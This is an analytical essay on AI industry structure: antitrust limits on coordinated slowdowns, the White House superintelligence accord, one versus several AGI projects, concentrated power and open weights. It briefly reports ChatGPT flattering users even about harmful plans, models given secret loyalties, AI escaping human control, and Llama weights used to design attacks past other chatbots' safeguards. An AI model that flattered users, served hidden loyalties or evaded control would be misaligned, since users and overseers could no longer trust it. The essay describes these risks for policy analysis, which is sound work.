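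In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as employees and asked the government to let competitors coordinate on a slower pace. Altman agreed with the aim and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis also supported a slower pace, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. But ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg saw no need for the whole industry to slow down, although his chief scientist had signed the July letter.

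The only joint commitment came on 29 September, when the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company promised four things:

- controls that monitor its models for dangerous abilities and stop them from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
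- an independent committee of the board that receives the results

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) finds no formal way to enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the companies can choose different auditors and tests.

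| 2026 | Who took part | What they promised | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July, employees' letter | More than 1,200 employees | Nothing; they asked the government for help | None |
| 12 September, Amodei's essay | Anthropic, joined by OpenAI | To give outside evaluators employee-like access | None |
| 29 September, accord | Six companies | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | None |
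| 3 December, follow-up meeting | The same six | Dates for carrying out the accord | None |

Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates from the December meeting. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards and will aim to have held a board committee meeting. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) gives a 120-day schedule under which a separate government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has until about the start of February to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

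Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from speeding up. Turning the four promises into law wouldn't change this, since companies would still choose their own speed. He still thinks audits could reduce risk by making companies work harder on safety. In his model, if each of three developers spent 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. The developers would use some of the extra protection to go faster, raising their research share from 50% to 75%. With the same safety effort under a common rule, the risk would be 4%.

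By these figures, if audits led every company to do five times as much safety work, the risk would fall slightly more than if one developer stopped almost entirely. The accord doesn't require such an increase, and Gan's model doesn't test how well audits work.

Of the nine leading companies in Epoch AI's June figures, the five American ones signed the accord and the four Chinese ones did not. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave China as the reason not to slow down at all, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Since Chinese models trailed American ones by about seven months on average, American companies could probably agree on a short delay without losing the lead. Chinese companies would have to join for a delay of several years, like the one in Gan's common rule.

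### What competition law allows

An agreement to slow down legally resembles a cartel agreement. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. A few kinds, such as price-fixing and limits on output, are illegal *per se*, so courts condemn them without considering any justification.

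Felstead, a lawyer at the Center for Law & AI Risk, warns that a coordinated pause might be illegal per se, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or sell products. He examines a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer would pause work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and other developers would pause work on similar models until they had dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pauses.

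| Arrangement | Legal risk in the United States | Practical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | No company can rely on the others |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which triggers the pauses | Intermediate | One company's failed test still stops another company's work |
| The companies sign a formal agreement with one another | High | Lawyers may advise against signing |

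The features that would make a pause effective, such as warnings to rivals, inspections and penalties for cheating, are also evidence that competitors have made an agreement.

Even under the rule of reason, a court might reject safety as a defence. An association of American engineers once banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous in engineering. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward an agreement to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly harm outsiders. But a company that guessed wrong could owe triple damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government did not.

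Joint research carries much less antitrust risk than an agreement to slow down. According to Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, American law requires courts to judge qualifying research partnerships under the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss. These protections don't cover agreements that restrict output. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but they focused on models that were already public, perhaps because sharing unreleased ones seemed legally riskier.

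OpenAI's charter could also create legal problems. Felstead points out that stopping alone involves no agreement, but that assisting a safety-conscious rival, as OpenAI also promised, could amount to an illegal agreement to withdraw from the market.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union explicitly bans agreements that limit production, investment or technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, even though the companies hadn't fixed prices.

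The same article allows an agreement that brings technical or economic progress, as long as consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is necessary and enough competition remains. The Commission used this exception when it approved an agreement by washing-machine makers to stop making or importing their least energy-efficient models. A shared minimum standard for AI safety would be similar, because companies could still compete to do better. A pause that stopped everyone from improving their models would be harder to justify under the exception.

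### Whether an exemption would shelter a cartel

Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". By early October, AI companies were asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US federal agencies that enforce competition law, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He argued that the two together would protect established companies from challengers. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a few companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". The Indian Express reported both remarks in *US FTC chair suspicious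 of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

The suspicion is economically sound, because a slowdown could be profitable even if AI weren't dangerous. Suppose three developers each earn 10 units a year and spend 6 of them on research, mainly to keep up with one another. If all three halve their research, none loses customers to the others and each one's profit rises from 4 to 7, but their customers wait longer for better models. A newcomer that kept spending would undermine the arrangement, so the three would also want rules that made entry difficult. Company leaders who support a joint slowdown may sincerely fear a disaster, but their support is weaker evidence of danger than a costly pause by a single company.

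If three developers can keep a safety agreement more easily than ten can (the fifth premise), they can also more easily keep an agreement to fix prices. Regular safety meetings would give them chances to discuss prices too.

Supporters of an exemption can reply that limiting research isn't the same as limiting sales, because companies that trained fewer new models could use the spare computing power to serve more customers with existing ones. Gan uses this argument to support treating safety limits differently from agreements on prices or output. He admits he can't show that customers would be better off, because his model doesn't include prices, and he doesn't claim an exemption would be harmless.

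Felstead would protect output limits only when companies can show that the limits reduce a specific danger. The process would be public, temporary and open to review. In the earlier example, the three developers could not permanently halve their research, because they would have to keep showing that the danger remained.

Several current and former officials think companies need no antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law doesn't prohibit genuine cooperation on safety. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any laboratory that had a concern. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already been discussing safety for weeks without a waiver.

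These officials are probably right about sharing warnings and test methods. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could usually exchange technical information about cyberattacks. But Mondaq notes that this policy doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) shows contributors still debating in November whether existing law could accommodate a joint slowdown. The companies can therefore talk about safety now, but they would take a serious legal risk if they agreed to slow down together. They could reduce that risk by asking the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance, which would expose the plan to more scrutiny than a broad exemption would.

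Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by ordering every developer to stop when its models reached a defined level of danger. A company that obeys a law isn't conspiring with its competitors, and a law can bind newcomers that never joined an agreement. But the companies' support for binding rules has limits. New York State Assembly member Alex Bores pointed out in September that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts.

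## The danger of concentrated power

When there are few enough AI developers that they could agree to slow down, each one also has more power than it would in a larger field. The main objection to a small field is about this power and rests on four premises.

1. Fewer developers means more power for each. A lone developer would control the money, staff and computing power that several companies now divide, and its customers would have no comparable model to switch to. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* adds that AI could let a small group do work that now takes a huge number of people. Amazon needs about 1.5 million, and its managers have to keep them willing to work.

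2. Fewer outsiders have the skill to expose wrongdoing. A developer might give a model a *secret loyalty*, so that it seems to serve its users but really works for one person or company. The people best able to detect this are those who build similar models, and if there is only one developer, they all work for it.

3. Closer ties to one government remove a check. A company can refuse a government, and a government can restrain a company, only while they are separate. *The main impact from automated AI production concentration* warns that a government that forces its way into AI development could become the centre of power itself. A firm is also easier to seize if machines do most of its work, because the new owners need fewer employees to cooperate.

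4. What people lose may not be recoverable. People without political power have often won it by striking or rebelling, but 80,000 Hours argues that neither would achieve much if AI did all the work and all the fighting. Dictators also die, whereas a government run by AI could go on enforcing a dead dictator's wishes.

The claim about permanence assumes AI that is far more capable and far more widely used than it was in 2026. Until AI reaches that point, employees have a lot of power, as OpenAI's staff showed when they helped bring Altman back in 2023. They would lose that power if AI took over most of their work.

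### One Western project or several

In the Forethought research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson ask what would change in the extreme case, if a single project, probably working closely with the American government, did all the West's most advanced AI development.

Merging Western companies into a single project would stop them racing one another, but the benefit could be smaller than it looks. Teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies without a merger. Separate companies also have reasons to examine one another's models and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. However, this comparison favors separate companies by assuming that governments could regulate them well. A single project might reduce racing considerably more than the voluntary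 White House accord does.

The effect on racing with China is harder to predict. A country with a long lead has time to pause before the most dangerous step, and a single project could lengthen the American lead by pooling computing power. But China might pool its computing power too. Suppose American companies would reach a dangerous level of AI in 36 months and Chinese companies in 43, a seven-month gap, equal to the recent average. If pooling cut the American time to 30 months and China did nothing, the lead would grow to 13 months. If China did the same and cut its time to 35 months, the lead would shrink to five.

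Bureaucracy could slow a large project, and China might try to hold it back by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A longer lead would help only if the project used the extra time to be careful, and politicians who had created it to beat China might find it hard to pause.

Theft could wipe out a lead, because anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without paying to train it. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and more money and government help for security. It would also attract more determined attackers.

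A made-up example shows how these effects compare. If attackers have a 20% chance of stealing from a single project, and three separate projects each face the same independent risk, the chance of at least one theft is 49%. To bring that chance down to 20%, each of the three would have to cut its risk to about 7%. But if the single project were such an attractive target that its risk rose to 40%, three projects would match it with a risk of about 16% each.

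Forethought thinks a single project would do less to stop China from stealing model weights than to stop thieves in general, because China has great resources and would have an even stronger motive to steal them. Stolen weights are also worth less if open models are nearly as good, and a thief would gain a lead of only a few months if open models continue to trail the best closed ones by about four months, as they did on average in 2026.

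The clearest drawback of a single project is the power it would have. Competing companies need to sell good products soon and at prices people will pay. A single project could keep its best model for itself, and the gap between its capabilities and everyone else's might become enormous. The government would probably be closer to it than to any one of five companies, if only because a president has limited time.

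Hadshar and Davidson are most confident that nobody should be sure a single project would be good. Their best guess is that it would do more harm than good by concentrating power, but they call this very uncertain. That guess could be wrong if governments can't protect several projects from theft, if regulation fails to slow Western companies, or if China wouldn't speed up much in response to a single project. They also think how well people design and run the arrangement matters more than whether it has one project or several.

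The same institute, Forethought, later studied how to run a single project well. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) collects this research, which is unfinished and which Forethought doesn't currently plan to continue. The series proposes a project led by the United States and modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Other countries would have real influence over a few important decisions, and the United States would make the rest.

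Another paper in the series considers whether the first project to build AGI might become, in effect, a world government, and therefore favours a coalition of democracies with explicitly temporary arrangements. A coalition would add checks without adding developers, but the country running the project from day to day would still be the first to know about any abuse.

### One developer or a few

A field of three to five developers is still small, but it avoids part of the danger. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, compares a single successful project to the ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner power over others and corrupts anyone who uses it. He argues that people behave well partly because others reward them for it and punish them when they don't, and that someone with enough power no longer depends on those rewards and hears less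 criticism.

Cotton-Barratt then considers what would change if there were three AI projects instead of one. He argues that projects competing to sell their services would make everyone else more capable, and that customers with a choice could demand evidence that a model had no secret loyalties. If one project behaved badly, the others could help punish it. He still worries that the three might collude. He says his essay is deliberately one-sided, in that it explains the danger of concentrated power without weighing it against the danger of projects racing each other.

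The table is a rough version of that comparison. The middle column is based on the assumption that each rival has an independent 40% chance of discovering and exposing a developer's misconduct. The last column comes from Gan's main calibration.

| Developers | Chance that a rival exposes misconduct | Probability of catastrophe in Gan's model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 6% |
| 2 | 40% | 53% |
| 3 | 64% | 75% |
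| 4 | 78% | 81% |
| 5 | 87% | 81% |

The first few rivals provide most of the protection against abuse of power, but they also cause most of the danger from racing, so there may be no number of developers that avoids both problems.

Rivals can restrain a developer only if they are close behind it. In autumn 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were close enough that a customer who distrusted one had two good alternatives. If one company's AI began to speed up its own development and the others couldn't catch up, they could quickly lose their ability to restrain that company.

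Having several developers protects people from a company better than it protects them from a government, because a government with several suppliers can replace one that refuses. Anthropic's dispute with the American government over surveillance and autonomous weapons became public, which might not have happened inside a secret government project, but OpenAI quickly took up the work that Anthropic had refused.

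AI companies describe the danger of concentrated power in terms compatible with an industry of only a few developers. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Our principles* contrasted a future in which "a small handful of companies" control superintelligence with one in which people hold that power, and promised to work for the second. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* points out that Altman's alternative is wide access to AI, not a range of competing providers.

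Access gives people less power if the provider can take it away. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models with less than a week's notice, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the coding start-up. Windsurf could still offer its customers Google's models. If there had been only one AI developer, it would have had nothing comparable to offer them.

### When many people depend on the same model

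Vipra and Korinek warned in 2023 that an error in a widely used model could spread to every product built on it. Someone who tampered with its training data could cause the same problem on purpose. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, sometimes even when they described harmful plans. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days, so a central provider can also correct a mistake for all its users, if somebody notices it.

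Adding developers helps only if their models fail in different ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

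The same attack can also work on several companies' models. Vipra and Korinek describe research that used the published weights of Meta's Llama to design attacks that got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. Separate developers may also depend on the same supplier. In November 2025 a faulty file at Cloudflare, which handles internet traffic for many websites, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude.

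Five developers that use similar data, methods and suppliers could be almost as vulnerable to a common fault as one, so shared failures are a weaker argument against a small field than they first appear. Variety among the models matters more than the number of companies, although a single company has less reason to maintain that variety.

### Influence over the rules

*Regulatory capture* happens when companies gain so much influence over their regulator that it serves their interests instead of the public's. Vipra and Korinek expect concentration to make this worse, because a few companies with a lot to lose can afford to lobby heavily. They report that Google, Microsoft and others pressed the European Union to put duties on businesses that use general-purpose models rather than on the companies that develop them.

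Companies can also benefit from rules that they seem to accept reluctantly. Suppose a safety rule costs every developer £10 million a year. That is 0.1% of annual income for a company that earns £10 billion, but 20% for one that earns £50 million. The rule may make both companies safer, and the large one may support it sincerely, but it also makes it harder for smaller companies to compete.

AI companies and their leaders have spent large sums on American politics. The political fund Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It supports candidates who want lighter regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger rules.

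This spending confirms that a few rich companies can try to shape their own regulation, but they were paying for opposite sides of the argument. A lone developer would have no rival to pay for the other side. Having several developers doesn't guarantee disagreement, however, since six companies signed the White House accord and agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Some supporters of a small field argue that it is easier for a regulator to watch, but the regulator may still find it harder to control.

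### Whether safeguards would last

People who want a small field can reply that the law could limit developers' power. It could stop a single project from lobbying politicians or buying political advertising, and require outside audits. Forethought also describes a project that would only train models and test their safety. The project would have to share models nearly as good as its best with many private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them.

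That arrangement would give customers a choice of products and make it harder for the project to charge monopoly prices, but every seller would depend on one supplier. The researchers object that a government could drop these safeguards by changing its policy, whereas a company with strong competitors has to offer good access or lose business. They doubt that anyone could make a project obey such rules once it had enormous power.

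Rules requiring telephone companies to lease their networks to competitors failed in the United States but have lasted in Britain. The US Telecommunications Act of 1996 made local telephone companies lease out parts of their networks. After a court ruling in 2004, the regulator dropped one of the most important requirements, and AT&T and MCI, two large competitors that had relied on it, soon sold themselves to local telephone companies. In Britain, BT has leased its network to rivals through a separate division, Openreach, since 2006, and the regulator still enforces the arrangement. Such rules would be harder to enforce on an AI developer, which could use its models to outthink the regulator in a way that a telephone company can't use its network.

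Auditors are similarly limited by the access companies give them. Anthropic and OpenAI have reportedly given outside evaluators less access than they promised, even with rivals and journalists watching. In an interview introduced by Qureshi, Hadshar also doubts that checks designed for human speeds would work against someone with a vast AI workforce. If a company's AI can do a year's work in a week, a court that takes a year to decide a case may rule too late to stop the company.

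Competition, however, protects only what customers are willing to pay for, which includes continued access but not every safety promise. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because its competitors might carry on, so in that case competition made a safeguard easier to withdraw.

Public officials can sometimes do better. State attorneys general could press OpenAI to keep its nonprofit in control because their states didn't depend on the company. 80,000 Hours worries that governments would have less reason to serve their citizens if most of their tax revenue came from AI companies instead of workers. Officials might then also hesitate to confront the companies.

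### If losing control of AI is the greater danger

People can misuse AI only if they can control it, so someone who thinks AI systems are likely to escape human control might accept more concentrated power to make that less likely. 80,000 Hours grants that a sole developer would have no competitors pushing it to neglect safety, and that fewer people would be able to misuse dangerous models.

A simple calculation shows when a lower risk of losing control of AI would be worth a higher risk of dictatorship. Suppose that having one project instead of several cuts the chance of losing control by a fifth but, if people keep control, raises the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 5% to 15%. Losing control counts as a loss of 1 and a dictatorship as a loss of 0.5.

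If several projects would bring a 10% chance of losing control, their expected loss is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.5, or about 0.12. The expected loss for one project is 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.15 × 0.5, or about 0.15, so several projects are better. If several projects would instead bring a 50% chance of losing control, the expected losses would be about 0.51 for several projects and 0.45 for one, so one would be better. The expected losses are equal when the chance of losing control with several projects is about 21%.

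Forethought's researchers estimate a less than 10% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend. They say that many people give a higher figure and that they haven't modelled the comparison. Their preference for several projects therefore depends partly on an estimate that many of their critics would reject.

It also depends on how much safer a single project would be. The table varies only that assumption, using the differences between three, two and one developers in Gan's main calibration.

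| How much one project cuts the chance of losing control | One project is better if the chance with several is above |
|---|---|
| 20%, as in the example | 21% |
| 29%, as in Gan's model when three developers become two | 16% |
| 92%, as in Gan's model when three developers become one | 5.5% |

With the largest cut, even someone who put the chance of losing control at 8% should prefer a single project. But a single Western project would still have China as a rival, so its position would be closer to that of one of Gan's two developers than to that of his lone developer. It would be under less pressure than either of the two as long as Chinese companies remained months behind.

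80,000 Hours adds that the prospect of one group gaining so much power could make the race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take fewer precautions when they have more to lose from a rival's victory. If companies and governments expected the winner to rule everyone else, they would have a strong reason to take risks to avoid coming second. Credible limits on what the winner could do would weaken that reason.

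Some precautions guard against both dangers. An audit for hidden goals in a model could find a loyalty that someone planted on purpose, as well as a goal that the model developed by accident during training.

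## The case for open development by many

An audit for hidden goals is most convincing when the auditor is independent of the company it audits. Supporters of open development go much further and want anyone with the skill to be able to examine, run and improve advanced AI. They disagree about what companies should make public, because "open" describes several practices that often occur separately.

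### What developers can open

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) treats openness as separate choices, each of which a developer can make to a different degree. The table distinguishes three of these choices from having many developers, which people often assume comes with them.

| | What outsiders get | What they still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | A trained model they can run and change | The data and methods that produced it |
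| Open source | The weights, the training data and the code | The computing power to train it again |
| Open research | Findings about how to build or control AI | A finished model |
| Many developers | A choice of suppliers | Any view of what happens inside them |

The distinction between open weights and open source follows the Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* (2026). Few strong models are fully open source. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, publishes the data and code behind its OLMo models, which are well behind the frontier. Open research can matter more than open weights or open source. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind almost every leading language model since, and competitors built on it without access to Google's weights.

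Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, says that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese and lists recent ones from Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. All four companies were already among the nine leaders in Epoch AI's June figures, and all are well funded. Alibaba is one of China's largest companies and has invested in Moonshot, while DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Their releases have let many more people use a strong model without creating many more frontier developers.

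Even using an open-weight model can take a lot of equipment. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* (2026). Stored at one byte per parameter, the model would fill the memory of 175 laptops with 16 gigabytes each, so most people who want to use it will rent computers from a large company.

Powerful companies can also benefit from openness. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) describes how leading firms use it to strengthen their hold on data, infrastructure or technical standards. Nvidia sells the chips on which people run downloaded models, so it has a commercial reason to support open weights. Closed developers have a commercial reason to oppose them. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute,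 which campaigns against monopolies, says that many warnings about safety are sincere, but that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper rivals.

The case for openness has four premises, though few people defend all of them: many outsiders find flaws that a few insiders miss, widespread AI strengthens defence, access spreads benefits and power, and shared findings remove the head start that developers race for.

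### More people looking for flaws

Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, writes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) that "safety is error correction." He argues that medicine, aviation and engineering improved because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and discover mistakes. If advanced AI could threaten humanity, he wants more of the best researchers working on the danger, including those outside a handful of private companies.

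Bostrom suggests that outsiders might help safety more than capability. Developers soon find out if their model is bad at mathematics, because its answers are wrong, but they may not find out that it is unsafe until something goes badly wrong. This makes it easier to be overoptimistic about safety, and outsiders have less reason to share that optimism. They may also be more willing to work on safety, since everyone benefits from it and nobody can easily sell it.

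Suppose a company's staff find 80 of 100 flaws in a model. If ten outside groups each have an independent 10% chance of finding any given flaw the staff missed, together they will find about 13 of the remaining 20. If all ten groups use the same tests, they will find only about two. The benefit of having many groups therefore depends on their testing in different ways.

Finding a flaw makes people safer only if somebody fixes it. Mazin Gilbert of the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation told Cybernews that people can fix the vulnerabilities in open models because they can see them (*Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, 2026). This works well when the flaw endangers the person running the model. A bank that runs an open-weight model will install a fix that stops strangers from tricking the model into revealing customers' data. But someone who downloaded the same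 model to attack the bank won't install a fix that makes the model refuse to help.

Published weights are also much harder to read than published code. They are a long list of numbers that doesn't explain why a model behaves as it does, and developers usually keep the training data secret. Some safety research still needs the weights, including work by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Outsiders can do other kinds of testing through a closed model's ordinary website. The search for flaws is therefore a reason to give researchers access to weights, but not necessarily to give everyone access.

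### Defence and the spread of power

In July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter from 25 organisations and wrote that "open models strengthen safety and cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). The letter, published as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compares open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. OpenAI, which keeps its own best models closed, signed later, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026).

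That month's break-in at Hugging Face gives Huang's claim some support. Philip Rathle, an executive at the software company Neo4j, told Cybernews that Hugging Face defended itself with open models because it couldn't get access to closed ones that were capable enough. OpenAI's closed models carried out the attack, so keeping their weights private had not prevented it. One incident doesn't show whether attackers or defenders would gain more if the strongest models were open to everybody.

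The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more modest argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they recommend addressing catastrophic risk mainly through *resilience*, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm. According to Austin ML Journal Club's summary of the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they consider it infeasible to stop AI from spreading and probably counterproductive to try. In a follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they estimate that restrictions can keep a dangerous ability out of general circulation for a few months at most.

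This argument requires only that secrecy fails soon, so that society needs the defences anyway. It can hold even if open models don't help defenders more than attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that defenders benefit from more time to prepare, which is a reason to delay some releases even if nobody can prevent them forever.

Others hope that many AI systems of similar strength would hold one another in check. The AI researcher who blogs as Beren argued in January 2026 that people in such a world could learn from mistakes, because a badly designed first system wouldn't control everything and better ones would soon replace it. If defence is at least as easy as attack, the well-behaved systems could contain a rogue one.

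Bostrom doubts that having many AI systems would be enough to protect people. He points out that competition among many humans did little to protect the other human-like species that once lived alongside them. Openness might even reduce the variety among systems that this protection depends on. If twenty developers start from the same published code, their systems may all have the same defect, and when one fails, the nineteen that are supposed to contain it could fail too.

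The premise about power has the most direct support. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. OpenAI's founders made a similar argument in 2015. Konwinski cites a recent Anthropic policy as an example of what worries him. The policy could secretly make the model's answers worse for users who seemed to be training a competing system, and Anthropic reversed it after researchers complained. A company can't secretly worsen the answers of a model that its customers have already downloaded.

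Downloading a model protects people from only some uses of its supplier's power. The supplier can still stop releasing new versions, which would leave customers who depend on its next model no better off than a closed company's customers.

### When sharing findings would slow the race

In Gan's model, complete openness removes both causes of the race, so it slows developers as much as a common rule would. Every developer immediately publishes all its findings about capability, so they all work from the same knowledge. Gan calls this "open source in its ideal form", though it is closer to open research.

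1. Nobody can get ahead. Every finding reaches all the developers at the same moment, so extra research brings all their arrival dates forward together. It doesn't change anyone's chance of winning the prize.
2. Each developer takes account of all the danger its research adds. When developers work separately, one that slows down makes only its own systems safer. When they share their findings, its research affects the speed and danger of the whole industry in the same proportion, so it makes the same trade-off as a common rule.

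In the earlier example of three developers, one that waited a month alone would lose 2.75% of its expected gain and cut the hazard by only 2%. If the developers shared their findings, one that slowed the common work by a month would lose only 0.25% and cut the hazard by the full 6%, so it would wait. Because it does only a third of the work, it would have to reduce its research by about three times as much to cause that delay, but the model doesn't count this as a further loss.

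In Gan's main calibration, complete sharing would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 6%, the same as under a common rule.

Gan gives three reasons why real publication falls short of this ideal. The first is delay, which would bring back part of the contest between developers. A developer that publishes four months late keeps a four-month head start. With his main settings, that would improve its odds against any one rival by about 35% and raise its chance of beating two evenly matched rivals from 33% to 40%.

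Developers can also keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again. And foreign rivals can read whatever domestic companies publish, an effect his model leaves out. A government could try to restrict the findings to domestic companies, but it would have to keep foreigners out of research shared by several competing firms.

A fourth difficulty is getting companies to take part. Each company has a lot to gain by keeping its best finding secret while the others publish everything. The same temptation undermines agreements to slow down, and a hidden idea may be harder to detect than a hidden data centre. Gan doesn't claim that companies would publish everything without enforcement.

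Open weights alone don't meet Gan's condition either. A rival that downloads a model can use it and learn from it, but doesn't get the unpublished methods that will produce the next one. The success of open-weight models in 2026 therefore doesn't test his result.

### When openness brings rivals closer

Bostrom reaches a much less encouraging conclusion. If all developers have the same algorithms and code, they differ mainly in computing power and data. More organisations can then work close to the frontier, which leaves the leader less room for caution.

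A close race makes it harder for a developer to pause for safety work. Suppose a developer needs six months of this work after the rest of its system is finished, perhaps because nobody can design the controls until the system exists. If rivals are a few weeks behind, it can do the work only by giving up its lead. Competition also makes it harder to accept a slower system for the sake of safety. If the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, a developer with a long lead could still use it for a while, but one in a close race probably couldn't. Bostrom adds that a larger group of competitors is more likely to include one that will go ahead without safeguards.

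Bostrom and Gan disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they consider different amounts of openness. Gan considers developers who share everything immediately, so none of them has a lead to protect or anything to gain from being faster. Bostrom considers developers who share enough to narrow one another's leads but still compete for the reward of finishing first.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, which of the two outcomes occurs depends on the size of the leader's lead and on enmity, which also represents the size of the prize. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity.

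| Effect of sharing | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Halves the lead only | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Halves both | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Halves the lead and cuts enmity by four-fifths | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

Openness makes the leader more careful only if it shrinks the prize by a larger proportion than it shrinks the lead. In this example, a policy that halved the lead and cut the prize by a third would make the race more dangerous.

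Open weights seem to reduce the commercial reward for coming first. Cybernews reports that Revolut, a European online bank, cut its coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's products to Chinese open-weight models. A company that can't charge much for coming first has less reason to hurry. But it also has lower future profits to protect, which is the explanation Becker and Milbourn favour for why rating agencies became less reliable when they faced more competition.

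The prize of lasting dominance is harder to reduce, because cheap access to slightly older models would do little to make it less attractive. Beren argues that close races make dominance less likely, since rivals can catch up before the leader secures its position, and that a developer a few months behind might then lose only some market share. This depends on how fast AI can improve itself. If its ability doubled every year, a four-month lead would make the leader 26% more capable than its nearest rival. If it doubled every two months, the same lead would make the leader four times as capable.

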